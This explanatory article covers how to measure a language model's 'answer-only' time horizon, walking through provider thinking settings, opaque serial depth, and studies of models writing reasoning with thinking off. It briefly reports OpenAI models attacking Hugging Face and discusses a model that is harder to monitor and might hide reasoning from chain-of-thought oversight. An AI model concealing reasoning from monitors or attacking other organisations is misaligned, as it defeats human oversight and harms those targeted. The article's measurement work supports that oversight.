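# Making sure a language model answers without written reasoning when its time horizon is measured

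## What an answer-only time horizon is and why written words matter

An answer-only time horizon measures how much a language model can work out without writing down any of its work. Evaluators give the model tasks of various lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and let it write only the final answer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with an answer-only horizon of four minutes solves about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. The measure combines research that expresses the ability of AI systems in human working time with research on how much of a model's reasoning has to appear as text that people can read.

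Enforcing the restriction is the hard part because many current models write out reasoning unless prevented, sometimes in a trace that the user never sees. A few lines of working can let a model easily solve a problem that it fails when it must answer immediately.

### How a written word carries a result forward

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. To add one token, the model runs its network once over all the text so far, in what is called a forward pass. Most language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that in an ordinary transformer, tokens pass from the lower layers to the higher ones, and each layer applies its mathematical operations in turn. The next token comes out of the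 top. The system appends it to the text, and the next forward pass starts at the bottom layer with the extended text.

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. Many models now have a thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes a separate reasoning trace before its reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as able to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond. "Internal" here means separate from the reply, but the trace still consists of tokens, and the model runs a forward pass to generate each one.

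A model that may write its working can add 42 + 79 one column at a time. It starts with the units, where 2 + 9 = 11, so it writes 1 and carries 1. It then adds 4, 7 and the carried 1 to get 12 in the tens column, which makes the answer 121. Each step needs only a small sum, and because the carry is written in the text, a later forward pass can use it.

A model that has to answer at once cannot write down the carry. If its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats 121 as a single token, the model must add the units, find the carry, add the tens and put the digits together in one forward pass through its layers. If every digit is its own token, the model has three forward passes, and the later ones can read the digits already written. It must still work out the carry internally, because it writes the hundreds digit first and the units digit last. The hundreds digit is 1 with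 or without a carry, since 4 + 7 is already more than 10. The tens digit, however, is 2 with the carry and 1 without, and the model has to write it before it has written anything about the units.

An answer-only response can take more than one forward pass, because an answer of several tokens takes several passes even if it contains no reasoning. A wrapper such as "Answer:" adds a few more. Its wording is fixed in advance, so it cannot record an intermediate result, such as a carry in addition, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute.

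Any current model can add 42 and 79 without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning begins to matter when a problem has many steps that each depend on the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the architectural reason. In a transformer, information can move up through the layers and sideways to later positions in the text, but not back down. A result that emerges near the top therefore has few layers left above it for further work. Once the model writes that result as a token, the result re-enters at the bottom and can be processed by all the layers again.

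### The horizon as a curve

The human-time scale comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research, the shortest taking about a second and the longest 30 hours. They paid close attention to the human side: over 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, 2,529 hours in all, with researchers' estimates filling in for 21 tasks that nobody had timed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, the team marked every attempt as a success or a failure, and they fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

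p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the chance that the model solves it, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential is 1, and p is one half. Kwa and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. With base 2, h stays the same and b is the amount by which the natural logarithm of the model's odds of success falls each time the task doubles in length.

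Their results also allow a rough estimate of b. They found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39, and a factor of five is 2.32 doublings, so b is about 1.39 / 2.32, or 0.6. An imaginary model with h = 4 minutes and b = 0.6 would have a 23% chance of succeeding at a 16-minute task, because b times the difference of the base-2 logarithms is 0.6 × (2 − 4) = −1.2, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) = 1 / 4.32. Its chance on a one-minute task would be 77%.

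The curve is shallow, so a model with a four-minute horizon still solves almost a quarter of the 16-minute tasks. Anyone who reads the horizon as the point where ability stops will be too confident. The slope of 0.6 comes from systems that could write freely and use tools, so an answer-only test needs a slope fitted to its own results.

The answer-only version uses the same curve but doesn't let the model write out its reasoning, which rules out many of METR's tasks. One of the shortest is to identify the shell script among four file names, which a single word can answer. One of the longest, about eight hours' work, is to write custom code that speeds up a trading backtest thirtyfold. It has no answer-only form because the work consists of writing, running and revising the code. An answer-only test needs problems that take people minutes and end in a short result, and mathematics problems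 with a numerical answer are an obvious choice. Comparing answer-only figures with METR's headline figures is therefore risky. In the 2025 paper, the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was around 110 minutes. An answer-only figure for o3 on mathematics would come from different tasks as well as a ban on written reasoning, so nobody could attribute the whole gap to the ban.

A time horizon is always specific to a kind of task and a kind of person, since the human times it is based on also vary with who does the work. On a small set of METR's internal coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

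The formula also assumes that difficulty for the AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which may not hold for horizons of a few minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and fits a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR software tasks. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the tasks in an answer-only test behave the same way, a small change in the success rate could mean a large change in the horizon, so a handful of undetected responses that contain reasoning could shift it by many minutes. Whether short mathematics problems have a similar flat stretch is an open question.

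### Opaque serial depth, and why safety researchers want the figure

An answer-only time horizon is mainly useful for oversight. It is of little use to customers, because it is measured without the written reasoning that helps a model most. Developers and outside investigators read chains of thought to learn what an AI agent is doing and why. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that this was one of the only ways anyone could piece together how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Reading chains of thought helps only to the extent that the model writes down its important reasoning. The hope is that hard tasks force it to, because a transformer cannot carry out a long chain of dependent steps without writing them down.

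To make that hope measurable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the model's computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They define the circuit's depth as the length of the longest path from input to output, so operations that can run at the same time don't add to it. Adding four numbers takes depth 2, because two pairs can be summed at the same time and the two results then combined. In their worked example, a small network with two hidden layers of four units, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3, so the depth is 9. Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

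Opaque serial depth is the longest path in a model's computation between two places where it passes through something people can read. In an ordinary transformer, every written token counts as readable, so the longest opaque path is one forward pass, however much the model writes. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds on this depth range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Each doubling of the text's length adds only 20 to the largest model's bound.

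Some experimental models pass their internal state from one step to the next without turning it into a token, so their opaque depth grows with the number of steps. A looped transformer, which runs tokens through the same block of layers several times before producing an output, falls between these models and a standard transformer.

A model's depth depends on what counts as readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a model that produces text by diffusion, refining a whole block of tokens over a series of steps. Its depth is 1.1 times that of an ordinary Gemma 4 model if the intermediate states are readable, but roughly 48 times greater if they are unreadable, because the calculation then counts all 48 steps.

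Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for settling such cases. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they count an output as a readable break if three conditions hold: the network first learned to produce it by imitating human-made text or other media, nobody has since enlarged the set of possible outputs beyond what that training covered, and nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, internal width d and a text of S tokens, the resulting depth is roughly

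L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens would come to 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Twice the text adds 60 to that, while twice the layers doubles it. Among open-source models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000.

A developer can work out a model's depth before training begins, but depth is only a limit. It doesn't show what the model has learned to do within that limit, which training can change considerably. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a method that teaches a model to compute several steps of its chain of thought in a single forward pass. The method is meant to let the model do more before it writes, but it leaves the depth unchanged. They therefore treat depth as a complement to tests of what models can do without chain of thought. Those tests measure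 what a model has learned, but someone has to choose the tasks and how to draw out the model's best performance.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made the question practical. Kahn reports that part of its network is a looped transformer, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The company had seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking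 text, and took this as a sign that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

An answer-only horizon is an attempt to quantify that kind of bound. If a model can do only short tasks without writing, long and intricate sabotage should leave written reasoning that people can read. This inference is reasonable but loose, because the curve has a long tail, as the 16-minute example showed, and a horizon on mathematics problems is at best indirect evidence about sabotage.

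### Three meanings of "no reasoning"

When someone reports that a model answered without reasoning, the statement can mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

Answering without written reasoning can mean that no reasoning is visible, so the reply contains only the final answer and its permitted wrapper. Anyone with the transcript can check this, though deciding what counts as a reasoning step takes some care, and researchers have developed metrics for it.

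Answering without written reasoning can mean that there are no hidden reasoning tokens, which the provider's system generates but does not show to the user. An evaluator cannot confirm this from the transcript. With a commercial model, an outside evaluator has to rely on the provider's settings and the token count that the provider reports.

"Without reasoning" can also mean without internal computation, but every model computes internally when it answers a question. To add 42 and 79 correctly, for example, it has to account for the carry from the ones column.

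An answer-only protocol tries to prevent both visible reasoning and hidden reasoning tokens, then measures how much a model can do with its internal computation alone. An answer-only response must contain neither. A response with forbidden text is non-compliant even if its answer is correct. This rule matters most for correct answers, because the model may have got them right by writing that text.

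Rohan Subramani's informal test of Astra, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, separates the three fairly well. The questions were multi-hop, meaning the answer to one part supplies the subject of the next. The model had a standing instruction not to reason and to give the answer on its first token. Subramani ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each, for a total of 540 samples per model. The replies showed no reasoning, and the provider's interface reported zero reasoning tokens on every sample.

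One set of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor was the person after whom a capital city's airport is named. When the question named the city, Astra answered correctly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30% of the time. When it named only the river the city lies on, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. Astra scored 62% when the question named a town on the river instead, and 20% when it only described the town.

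That decline is evidence that the model was not secretly writing out its steps, since a model doing so should have found the longest version little harder than the shortest. Subramani makes a similar argument from the fact that Astra sometimes misses the hardest questions. The decline does not prove that the reported zero is correct. Luck may also have raised the scores, including the 20% on the longest chain, because most surnames have between four and nine letters and a guess among half a dozen elements will sometimes be right.

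Subramani also estimates that, puzzles aside, the questions Astra answered unreliably would take a person who knew the relevant facts less than two minutes, and describes multi-hop questions as particularly ill-suited to answer-only attempts. The same model under the same restriction could therefore have a much shorter time horizon when measured on these questions than on mathematics problems.

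## What the thinking settings of current models switch off

An evaluator who wants answer-only responses usually starts with the provider's setting for thinking. These settings work in different ways, and on several of the newest models they can't turn thinking off. Providers also change how the settings work from one model to the next, so a description of a setting applies only to a specific model on a specific date.

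### How the controls work

Qwen3, a family of openly released models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most transparent control, because anyone can run the models on their own hardware and read the exact text that goes in. A chat template produces that text by turning a conversation into a single sequence of tokens, with markers showing whose turn it is. In thinking mode, the template stops where the model's turn begins, and the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning trace, a closing marker and then the reply. If the evaluator sets the enable_thinking flag to false, the template itself adds the opening marker, some blank space and the closing marker. The model then starts writing after a trace that looks finished, and it was trained to write the reply at that point.

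The flag changes only the text the model reads, so the model can still work through the problem in its reply, and many models do.

An empty thinking block works only if the developers trained the model to respond to one. The Qwen3-Thinking-2507 models always think. Their template opens a thinking block without closing it, so the off flag may have no effect, and an evaluator who doesn't read the output could record a reasoning run as an answer-only one. Because the weights are public, someone could add the closing marker by hand, but that would probably put the model in a situation its training never covered. A hybrid Qwen3 model, which has both modes, can answer without thinking, but it is a different network, so its score would not show what the Thinking model can do.

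To turn off thinking in a commercial model, an evaluator usually sends a parameter with the question. The provider's system then acts on it in a way the evaluator can't see, perhaps by inserting an empty thinking block. Anthropic's August 2026 guide to Claude Opus 5 documents a parameter that sets thinking to "disabled". It also describes a change in the default. If a request leaves the parameter out, Claude Opus 4.8 runs without thinking, but Opus 5 runs with it. Opus 5 also omits the text of its thinking by default, so the thinking part of the response arrives empty. An evaluator who reran an old script without the parameter on Opus 5 and read only the replies would see short answers and no reasoning, and would credit the model with an ability that depended on thinking.

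Anthropic restricts the off setting too. Opus 5 has five effort levels, and the API returns an error if thinking is set to "disabled" at either of the two levels above high. The Claude app doesn't let users turn thinking off for Opus 5, so a test has to use the API. With thinking off, the model occasionally puts internal tags in its visible reply. A strict checker would mark such a reply as non-compliant, although it may contain no reasoning.

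DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a similar parameter. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six models with thinking on and off. They set DeepSeek's parameter to "disabled" for the no-thinking runs.

OpenAI instead uses an effort level, with named steps from "none" to "max", though a model may support only some of them. Microsoft's developer reference page, *ReasoningEffort type*, lists GPT-5.1 as the first model to accept "none", at which it performs no reasoning. GPT-5 Pro accepts only "high". Lei and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at "none", and OpenAI lists "none" among the levels for GPT-5.6. As of November 2026, however, OpenAI rejects requests that set the effort to "none" on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol supports neither "none" nor "minimal".

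If the same rule applied when Rohan Subramani tested Astra, no setting had switched off its reasoning. The model could have reasoned but, under his instruction, apparently didn't, so he recorded zero reasoning tokens.

Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a token budget, which guides how many thinking tokens they use. According to Google's guide of September 2026, a budget of 0 disables thinking on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a minimum budget of 128, and its thinking cannot be disabled. A model may exceed a positive budget.

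Google Cloud describes the zero budget more cautiously in *Thinking*, also from September 2026. It promises that no thought content will be returned with the response, but warns that reasoning-style text may still appear in the output. An evaluator needs a broader promise that the model won't generate any reasoning, whether or not it is returned.

A cap on total output length is different from a thinking budget. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all count reasoning tokens towards the output cap, and Google specifies that the model doesn't adjust its thinking to fit the cap. A tight cap on a model that thinks will often produce an empty response, because the model reaches the cap before it starts its answer.

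### Off, minimal and low

For its Gemini 3 models, Google replaced the budget with thinking levels, the lowest of which is minimal. Google describes minimal as equivalent to no thinking for most queries but adds that it "does not guarantee that thinking is off", because the model may still reason a little on complex tasks. Google Cloud calls it as close as possible to a zero budget. Lei and colleagues could not set Gemini-3-Flash any lower than minimal. They classed the setting as "near-off" and kept it separate from the strict off settings of their other five models.

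Some newer models don't accept even the "minimal" setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts it, but Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash return an error. Google's October 2026 guide, *Gemini thinking*, lists "low" as the lowest level for Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 Flash, and "medium" as the default for both.

A model set to low effort may still think. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the Claude 4.6 models that Claude decides whether to think based on the request's complexity. At the default effort it almost always thinks, and at lower levels it may skip thinking on simple problems. OpenAI's models likewise use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks at any given effort level.

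This is a particular problem for measuring time horizons, because the long tasks determine how far the horizon extends. If a model answers one-minute problems directly but uses hidden reasoning on ten-minute ones, its success curve would look shallower and its horizon longer than its answer-only ability justifies. An evaluator who found no reasoning in a sample of easy questions would learn little about whether the model reasons on hard ones.

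Software between the evaluator and the provider can also change the setting. Vercel runs a gateway that sends requests to models from many companies. For Gemini 3 models, its shared effort setting translates low to low and every other level to high, so a request for minimal effort becomes a request for high effort unless the evaluator uses Google's own parameter. A developer on Google's forum reported a different mismatch in *OpenAI-compat API rejects reasoning_effort="minimal" for Gemini 3 Flash*. Google's documentation listed minimal as a valid level, but the interface rejected it and permitted only high, low, medium and none. This is one user's report, and Google may have fixed the fault since. The interface listed none as valid even though Google does not support turning thinking off completely on Gemini 3 Flash, so an accepted setting is weak evidence that the model isn't thinking.

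### Which models accept a prefilled answer

An evaluator can also try to skip the thinking stage by prefilling the model's turn with an opening such as "The answer is" for the model to continue. Prefilling is always possible on a local model, because the evaluator controls the entire text. On a hosted model, it is possible only if the provider offers an interface that continues an unfinished turn.

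Lei and colleagues prefilled the start of the answer for three Qwen3 models and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose interface allows it. They did not do this for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash because they could not verify that either provider allowed it. They also gave all six models a weaper version, with the opening placed in the user's message. A model can ignore an opening there more easily because its own turn still begins empty.

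To use the true prefill, the team also had to move the largest Qwen3 model from a hosted service to local hardware, use a different version of DeepSeek, and give the two smaller Qwen3 models a limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024. These changes could account for part of any difference between the prefilled and ordinary runs. The team did not test Claude.

The table combines these findings with the providers' documentation. The DeepSeek and Qwen3 settings and the prefill column come from Lei and colleagues, except in the row for the always-thinking Qwen3 models.

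| Model | Can thinking be fully disabled? | What the lowest setting does | Are hidden reasoning tokens reported? | Does it accept a prefilled answer? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No | Reduces reasoning; the lowest level on GPT-6.1 Sol is low | Yes, as a count | Not tested | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 | Yes, at effort none | Requests no reasoning | Yes, as a count | Could not be verified for GPT-5.4; GPT-5.6 not tested | 2026 |
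| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at effort high or below | Turns thinking off; stray tags may appear in the reply | Included in billed output; text omitted by default | Not tested | August 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | Low: reduces thinking | Yes, as a count | Not tested | October 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | Minimal: no thinking on most queries, without a guarantee | Yes, as a count | Could not be verified | October 2026 |
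| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with a budget of 0 | Returns no thought content; reasoning may appear in the reply | Yes, as a count | Not tested | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | Disables the thinking mode | Any readable reasoning returned counts as visible text in the study | Yes | 2026 |
| Qwen3-4B and 32B, run locally | Yes | Inserts an empty thinking block | Nothing is hidden | Yes | 2026 |
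| Qwen3-Thinking-2507, run locally | No | The off flag may have no effect | Nothing is hidden | Possible, but outside the model's normal format | 2025 release |

### What an evaluator can check

With a local model, the evaluator can save every token and confirm that only the template's fixed text appears between the question and the answer. A closed interface offers only indirect evidence, the most useful being the usage report. OpenAI returns the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response, and Google returns a similar count of thought tokens. An evaluator should record these counts for every response, since an average close to zero could hide a few long traces on the hardest problems.

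A model can produce a lot of hidden reasoning even on easy questions. In a sample run published by Google Cloud, a model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and 886 of the run's 1,525 total tokens are thinking tokens. A program that saved only the visible reply would not record the thinking tokens.

The reasoning text an API returns is a poorer guide to how much the model reasoned. OpenAI never returns the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. Google attaches an encrypted signature to every thinking step, even if the model barely reasoned. The summary beside it may be empty because the request was simple or because the evaluator had not enabled summaries, so an empty summary doesn't establish that no reasoning took place.

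If a provider doesn't count thinking tokens separately, an evaluator can check for hidden reasoning by comparing the billed output tokens with the length of the visible reply. Anthropic bills thinking tokens as output even if it doesn't return their text. If a reply contains only the number 50 and a short wrapper, perhaps ten tokens in all, but the bill shows 400 output tokens, the model almost certainly produced hidden reasoning. A gap of a few tokens doesn't prove that it did, because providers may also count formatting that the user never sees, as OpenAI does.

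The cap on total output could be a stricter test for hidden reasoning. If a provider counts reasoning tokens towards the cap and enforces it, a complete answer under a cap of 20 tokens cannot have followed a long hidden trace. It could still have followed a short one, so the cap should leave little more room than the answer and its wrapper need. Evaluators should decide in advance how to score responses that run out of tokens before any answer appears. Dropping them would remove the questions on which the model tried to reason and raise the success rate on the rest. Counting them as failures could understate what the model can do when it answers immediately.

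By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carry available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation into later ones, so each test question should start a new conversation. OpenAI also lets developers change the effort level partway through a conversation on supported GPT-6 and later models, but the response still shows the original level, so the level in a log may not be the one that applied.

All of these checks rely on the company whose model is being tested. Providers charge for reasoning tokens and would lose revenue by leaving some out of the count, which makes deliberate undercounting less likely. The count could still be wrong because of errors or a definition of "reasoning token" that omits some of the work. When Lei and colleagues judged whether a response was answer-only, they considered any sign of reasoning that the provider returned. If the provider returned none, they could use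 only the visible text.

Lei and colleagues note that researchers have recovered readable text from encrypted reasoning blocks by transferring them to weaker models from the same provider. An evaluator could in principle use the same method to check whether a supposedly direct answer had a reasoning trace behind it. This may no longer work for OpenAI's newer systems, because OpenAI now removes reasoning from the context when a user moves to a less capable model, to guard against others copying its models.

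### How the settings shape a comparison

A strict comparison would include only models whose thinking an evaluator can turn off. It would include the hybrid Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but exclude GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The excluded models are among the most important for anyone concerned about what AI systems can do without readable reasoning.

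The alternative is to run every model at its lowest available setting and accept that the settings are unequal. Lei and colleagues did this with Gemini-3-Flash. They included it in their averages over six models, but when they reported how much a strict answer-only instruction lowered accuracy, they used only the five models with thinking fully disabled. This is a reasonable compromise, provided readers notice which models each average covers.

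Differences in the available settings would cause a more serious problem in a chart of answer-only horizons over time. GPT-5.6 can run at an effort level of none and GPT-6 Astra cannot, so a rise between the two might come from greater ability in a forward pass, hidden reasoning at the higher setting, or both. Running GPT-5.6 at both none and low would give some idea of how much the setting adds, but it would not settle the cause of the rise, because two models can use the same effort level differently.

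An evaluator can also keep a model like Astra in the comparison by setting it to its lowest effort level, telling it to answer immediately, and accepting only responses with a reported count of zero reasoning tokens. If nearly every response passes, as in Subramani's test, it matters much less that the model has no setting to turn reasoning off. If many responses fail, the evaluator must either discard them or score them as wrong, and the measured horizon will depend on that choice.

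## What models write when thinking is switched off

With thinking off, how often a model reasons in its reply depends heavily on the question. Most models answer a yes/no question with only a yes or no, but they almost never answer a mathematics problem with only a number, which complicates measuring an answer-only time horizon on such problems.

### Sorting the text in a reply

The most detailed evidence comes from Lei and colleagues, who ran their six models on six established benchmarks, two for each of three answer spaces (sets of permitted answers). BoolQ and StrategyQA ask yes/no questions. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams on academic and professional subjects. GSM8K and MATH contain open-ended mathematics problems, for which the model has to produce the answer itself. The two smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, answered all 36,350 questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash,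 GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and the largest Qwen3 model each answered a selection of 5,687.

The team split every response into a final answer and visible text. The final answer is the last one a program can extract. The visible text is everything readable before that answer, whether in a returned reasoning trace or in the reply itself. They then applied three measures.

The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of responses in which the program can extract an answer and finds nothing of substance outside the box that holds it. A response fails if it adds an explanation after the answer or gives a bare answer in the wrong format.

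The relevance score measures how closely the visible text relates to the question. An embedding model turns the question and the text into vectors, or lists of numbers, which are similar when the passages are related. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or 0 if the response has no visible text. A paraphrase of the question can score as high as a calculation, so Lei and colleagues don't use relevance alone to detect reasoning.

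The Explicit Inference Rate is the share of responses whose visible text contains a reasoning step, as judged by another model, GPT-5.5. The judge is given the question and the visible text, but not the final answer, the name of the model being tested or the setting. It assigns one of five labels: generic or off-topic text, paraphrase, relevant text without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. Only explicit reasoning counts towards the rate. A single deduction, calculation, comparison or elimination is enough for that label, even if it is wrong.

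Suppose a model has to add 42 and 79. It might write "2 + 9 = 11, carry 1, so 121" or "Let me think about this. The answer is 121". Only the first response contains explicit inference, but neither is answer-only.

The table shows four real responses to an MMLU question about the share of GDP that the United States spent on its military in 2017. The options were 1%, 3%, 6% and 10%, and all four responses correctly chose 3%, option B. The word counts and relevance scores come from Lei and colleagues, and the last column shows the result of applying the judge's rubric to the wording.

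| Model and condition | Visible text before the answer | Words | Relevance | Answer-only? | Explicit inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, told to give no reasoning | None | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | "The correct answer is:" | 4 | 0.310 | No | No, a generic opening |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking off | Puts the share at about 3% to 3.5% and concludes that B is correct | 23 | 0.896 | No | Borderline |
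| Gemini-3-Flash, "Think step by step" | Divides military spending by GDP and rules out the other options | 144 | 0.831 | No | Yes |

DeepSeek's response is borderline. The figure alone would count as relevant text without inference, but the model then draws a conclusion from it. Borderline cases like this may explain some of the difference between GPT-5.5 and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 found explicit inference in 46% of multiple-choice responses written with thinking off, and Opus found it in 41%.

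The Empty-Thinking Rate is stricter than some answer-only protocols would be. An evaluator might well accept "The correct answer is:" before the answer. The rate of acceptable responses would then lie between the Empty-Thinking Rate and the share of responses without explicit inference.

### Thinking on, thinking off, and "Think step by step"

Lei and colleagues first ran the models with thinking on. They then turned it off and asked only for the final answer in a box. Finally, they kept it off and added the words "Think step by step".

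The prompt for the thinking-off runs did not tell the models to leave out their working, so a model could write a full solution without disobeying an instruction. These runs therefore measure the effect of the setting alone. They are also the closest match to the "non-thinking" scores that developers publish.

With thinking on, almost no responses were answer-only. With thinking off, most models gave answer-only responses to 80–100% of the yes/no questions. On multiple-choice questions, the rate ranged from near zero to 95% across models, and on open-ended mathematics it was close to zero for all six models.

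The Explicit Inference Rate with thinking off was 5% on yes/no questions, 46% on multiple choice and 99.7% on open-ended mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote at least one reasoning step in 99.9% of its open-ended responses. The first three figures pool responses from all six models, but about three quarters came from the two smaller Qwen3 models, so the figures don't describe a typical model. The ordering is more reliable, because every model wrote more explicit reasoning on multiple choice than on yes/no questions, and more again on open-ended ones. Lei and colleagues call this pattern "thinking inertia".

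None of Gemini-3-Flash's responses counted as answer-only on any type of question. But its lowest thinking setting didn't turn thinking off completely, and the team also counted signs of reasoning other than text as violations, so this result doesn't show that the model always wrote out its working.

The team ran Qwen3-32B on local hardware, and the results show how the three conditions affected accuracy. Each cell gives accuracy first and the Empty-Thinking Rate second.

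| Benchmark | Answer space | Thinking on | Thinking off | Off, with "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | 89.2% / 0% | 89.4% / 100% | 89.1% / 38.3% |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no | 81.5% / 0% | 71.3% / 100% | 75.7% / 6.0% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 85.3% / 0% | 82.7% / 79.2% | 84.1% / 1.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 65.9% / 0% | 69.1% / 38.0% | 68.6% / 0.5% |
| GSM8K | Open-ended | 93.1% / 0% | 93.4% / 0% | 94.2% / 0% |
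| MATH | Open-ended | 59.1% / 0% | 72.3% / 0% | 72.5% / 0% |

On StrategyQA, the thinking-off score is an answer-only score, because every response was just a yes or no and a local model has no hidden reasoning tokens. The model answered 71.3% of the questions correctly this way, 75.7% when it wrote out some steps, and 81.5% in its thinking mode. Writing probably helps because StrategyQA questions require the model to combine several facts. On BoolQ, where each question comes with a passage to consult, writing made no difference.

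"Think step by step" barely changed accuracy on the mathematics problems either, but here the reason was that the model was already writing out its steps on every problem with thinking off. An evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures could mistake Qwen3-32B's 93% on GSM8K for its accuracy without reasoning, and wrongly conclude that it gains almost nothing from being allowed to reason.

The token limit probably caused the low MATH score with thinking on. The two smaller Qwen3 models were limited to 4,096 tokens per response with thinking on, and many reasoning traces on MATH problems are longer than that, so these runs can't show how much the thinking mode adds on hard mathematics.

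Adding "Think step by step" to the prompt made most models write out their reasoning again, even on yes/no questions. Qwen3-235B answered one BoolQ question with just "no", but with the added instruction it wrote 124 words before giving the same answer. GPT-5.4, the main exception, still mostly gave only the answer to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. This suggests that developers can train a model to keep its replies short when its reasoning setting is off.

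Larger models were not consistently better at answering directly. With thinking off, the Explicit Inference Rate on multiple-choice questions was 49% for the smallest Qwen3 model, 37% for the middle one and 69% for the largest. The largest ran through a provider's interface, so something besides size may have contributed to its rate.

### Which subjects get a direct answer

The three answer spaces differ in their questions as well as their formats. GSM8K problems need arithmetic and BoolQ questions mostly don't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from that of content. Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions for different answer spaces and found that format matters by itself. They also tested the effect of content by comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options.

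With thinking off, Qwen3-32B's share of answer-only responses varied widely by subject: 95.5% for humanities questions, 87.7% for social science and 36.4% for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Its accuracy rose as that share fell, from 71.6% in the humanities to 88.3% in social science and 91.3% in STEM. The other three models with subject results, the remaining Qwen3 models and DeepSeek, also had their highest accuracy and lowest Empty-Thinking Rate in STEM.

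With thinking switched off, a model may still write out its working on subjects where it scores well. High accuracy is not a reliable sign that it finds the questions easy, because the accuracy depends partly on that working. In abstract algebra, Qwen3-32B scored 92% with thinking off, and none of its responses was answer-only. When a strict instruction made every response answer-only, it scored 72% on the same 100 questions.

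The results by subject fit a division between questions that need calculation and questions that need recall. Neither of the two smaller Qwen3 models gave any answer-only responses in abstract algebra, college mathematics or high school mathematics. In sociology, the 4-billion-parameter model gave answer-only responses to 94.5% of questions, and the 32-billion-parameter model gave them to all questions.

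In some subjects, how often a response contained only the answer depended much more on the model. On professional law, the smaller of the two models gave only the answer 11.5% of the time, and the larger did so 98.6% of the time. On questions about moral scenarios, the figures were 0% and 100%. An evaluator therefore can't check compliance on one model and assume that a related model will behave the same way.

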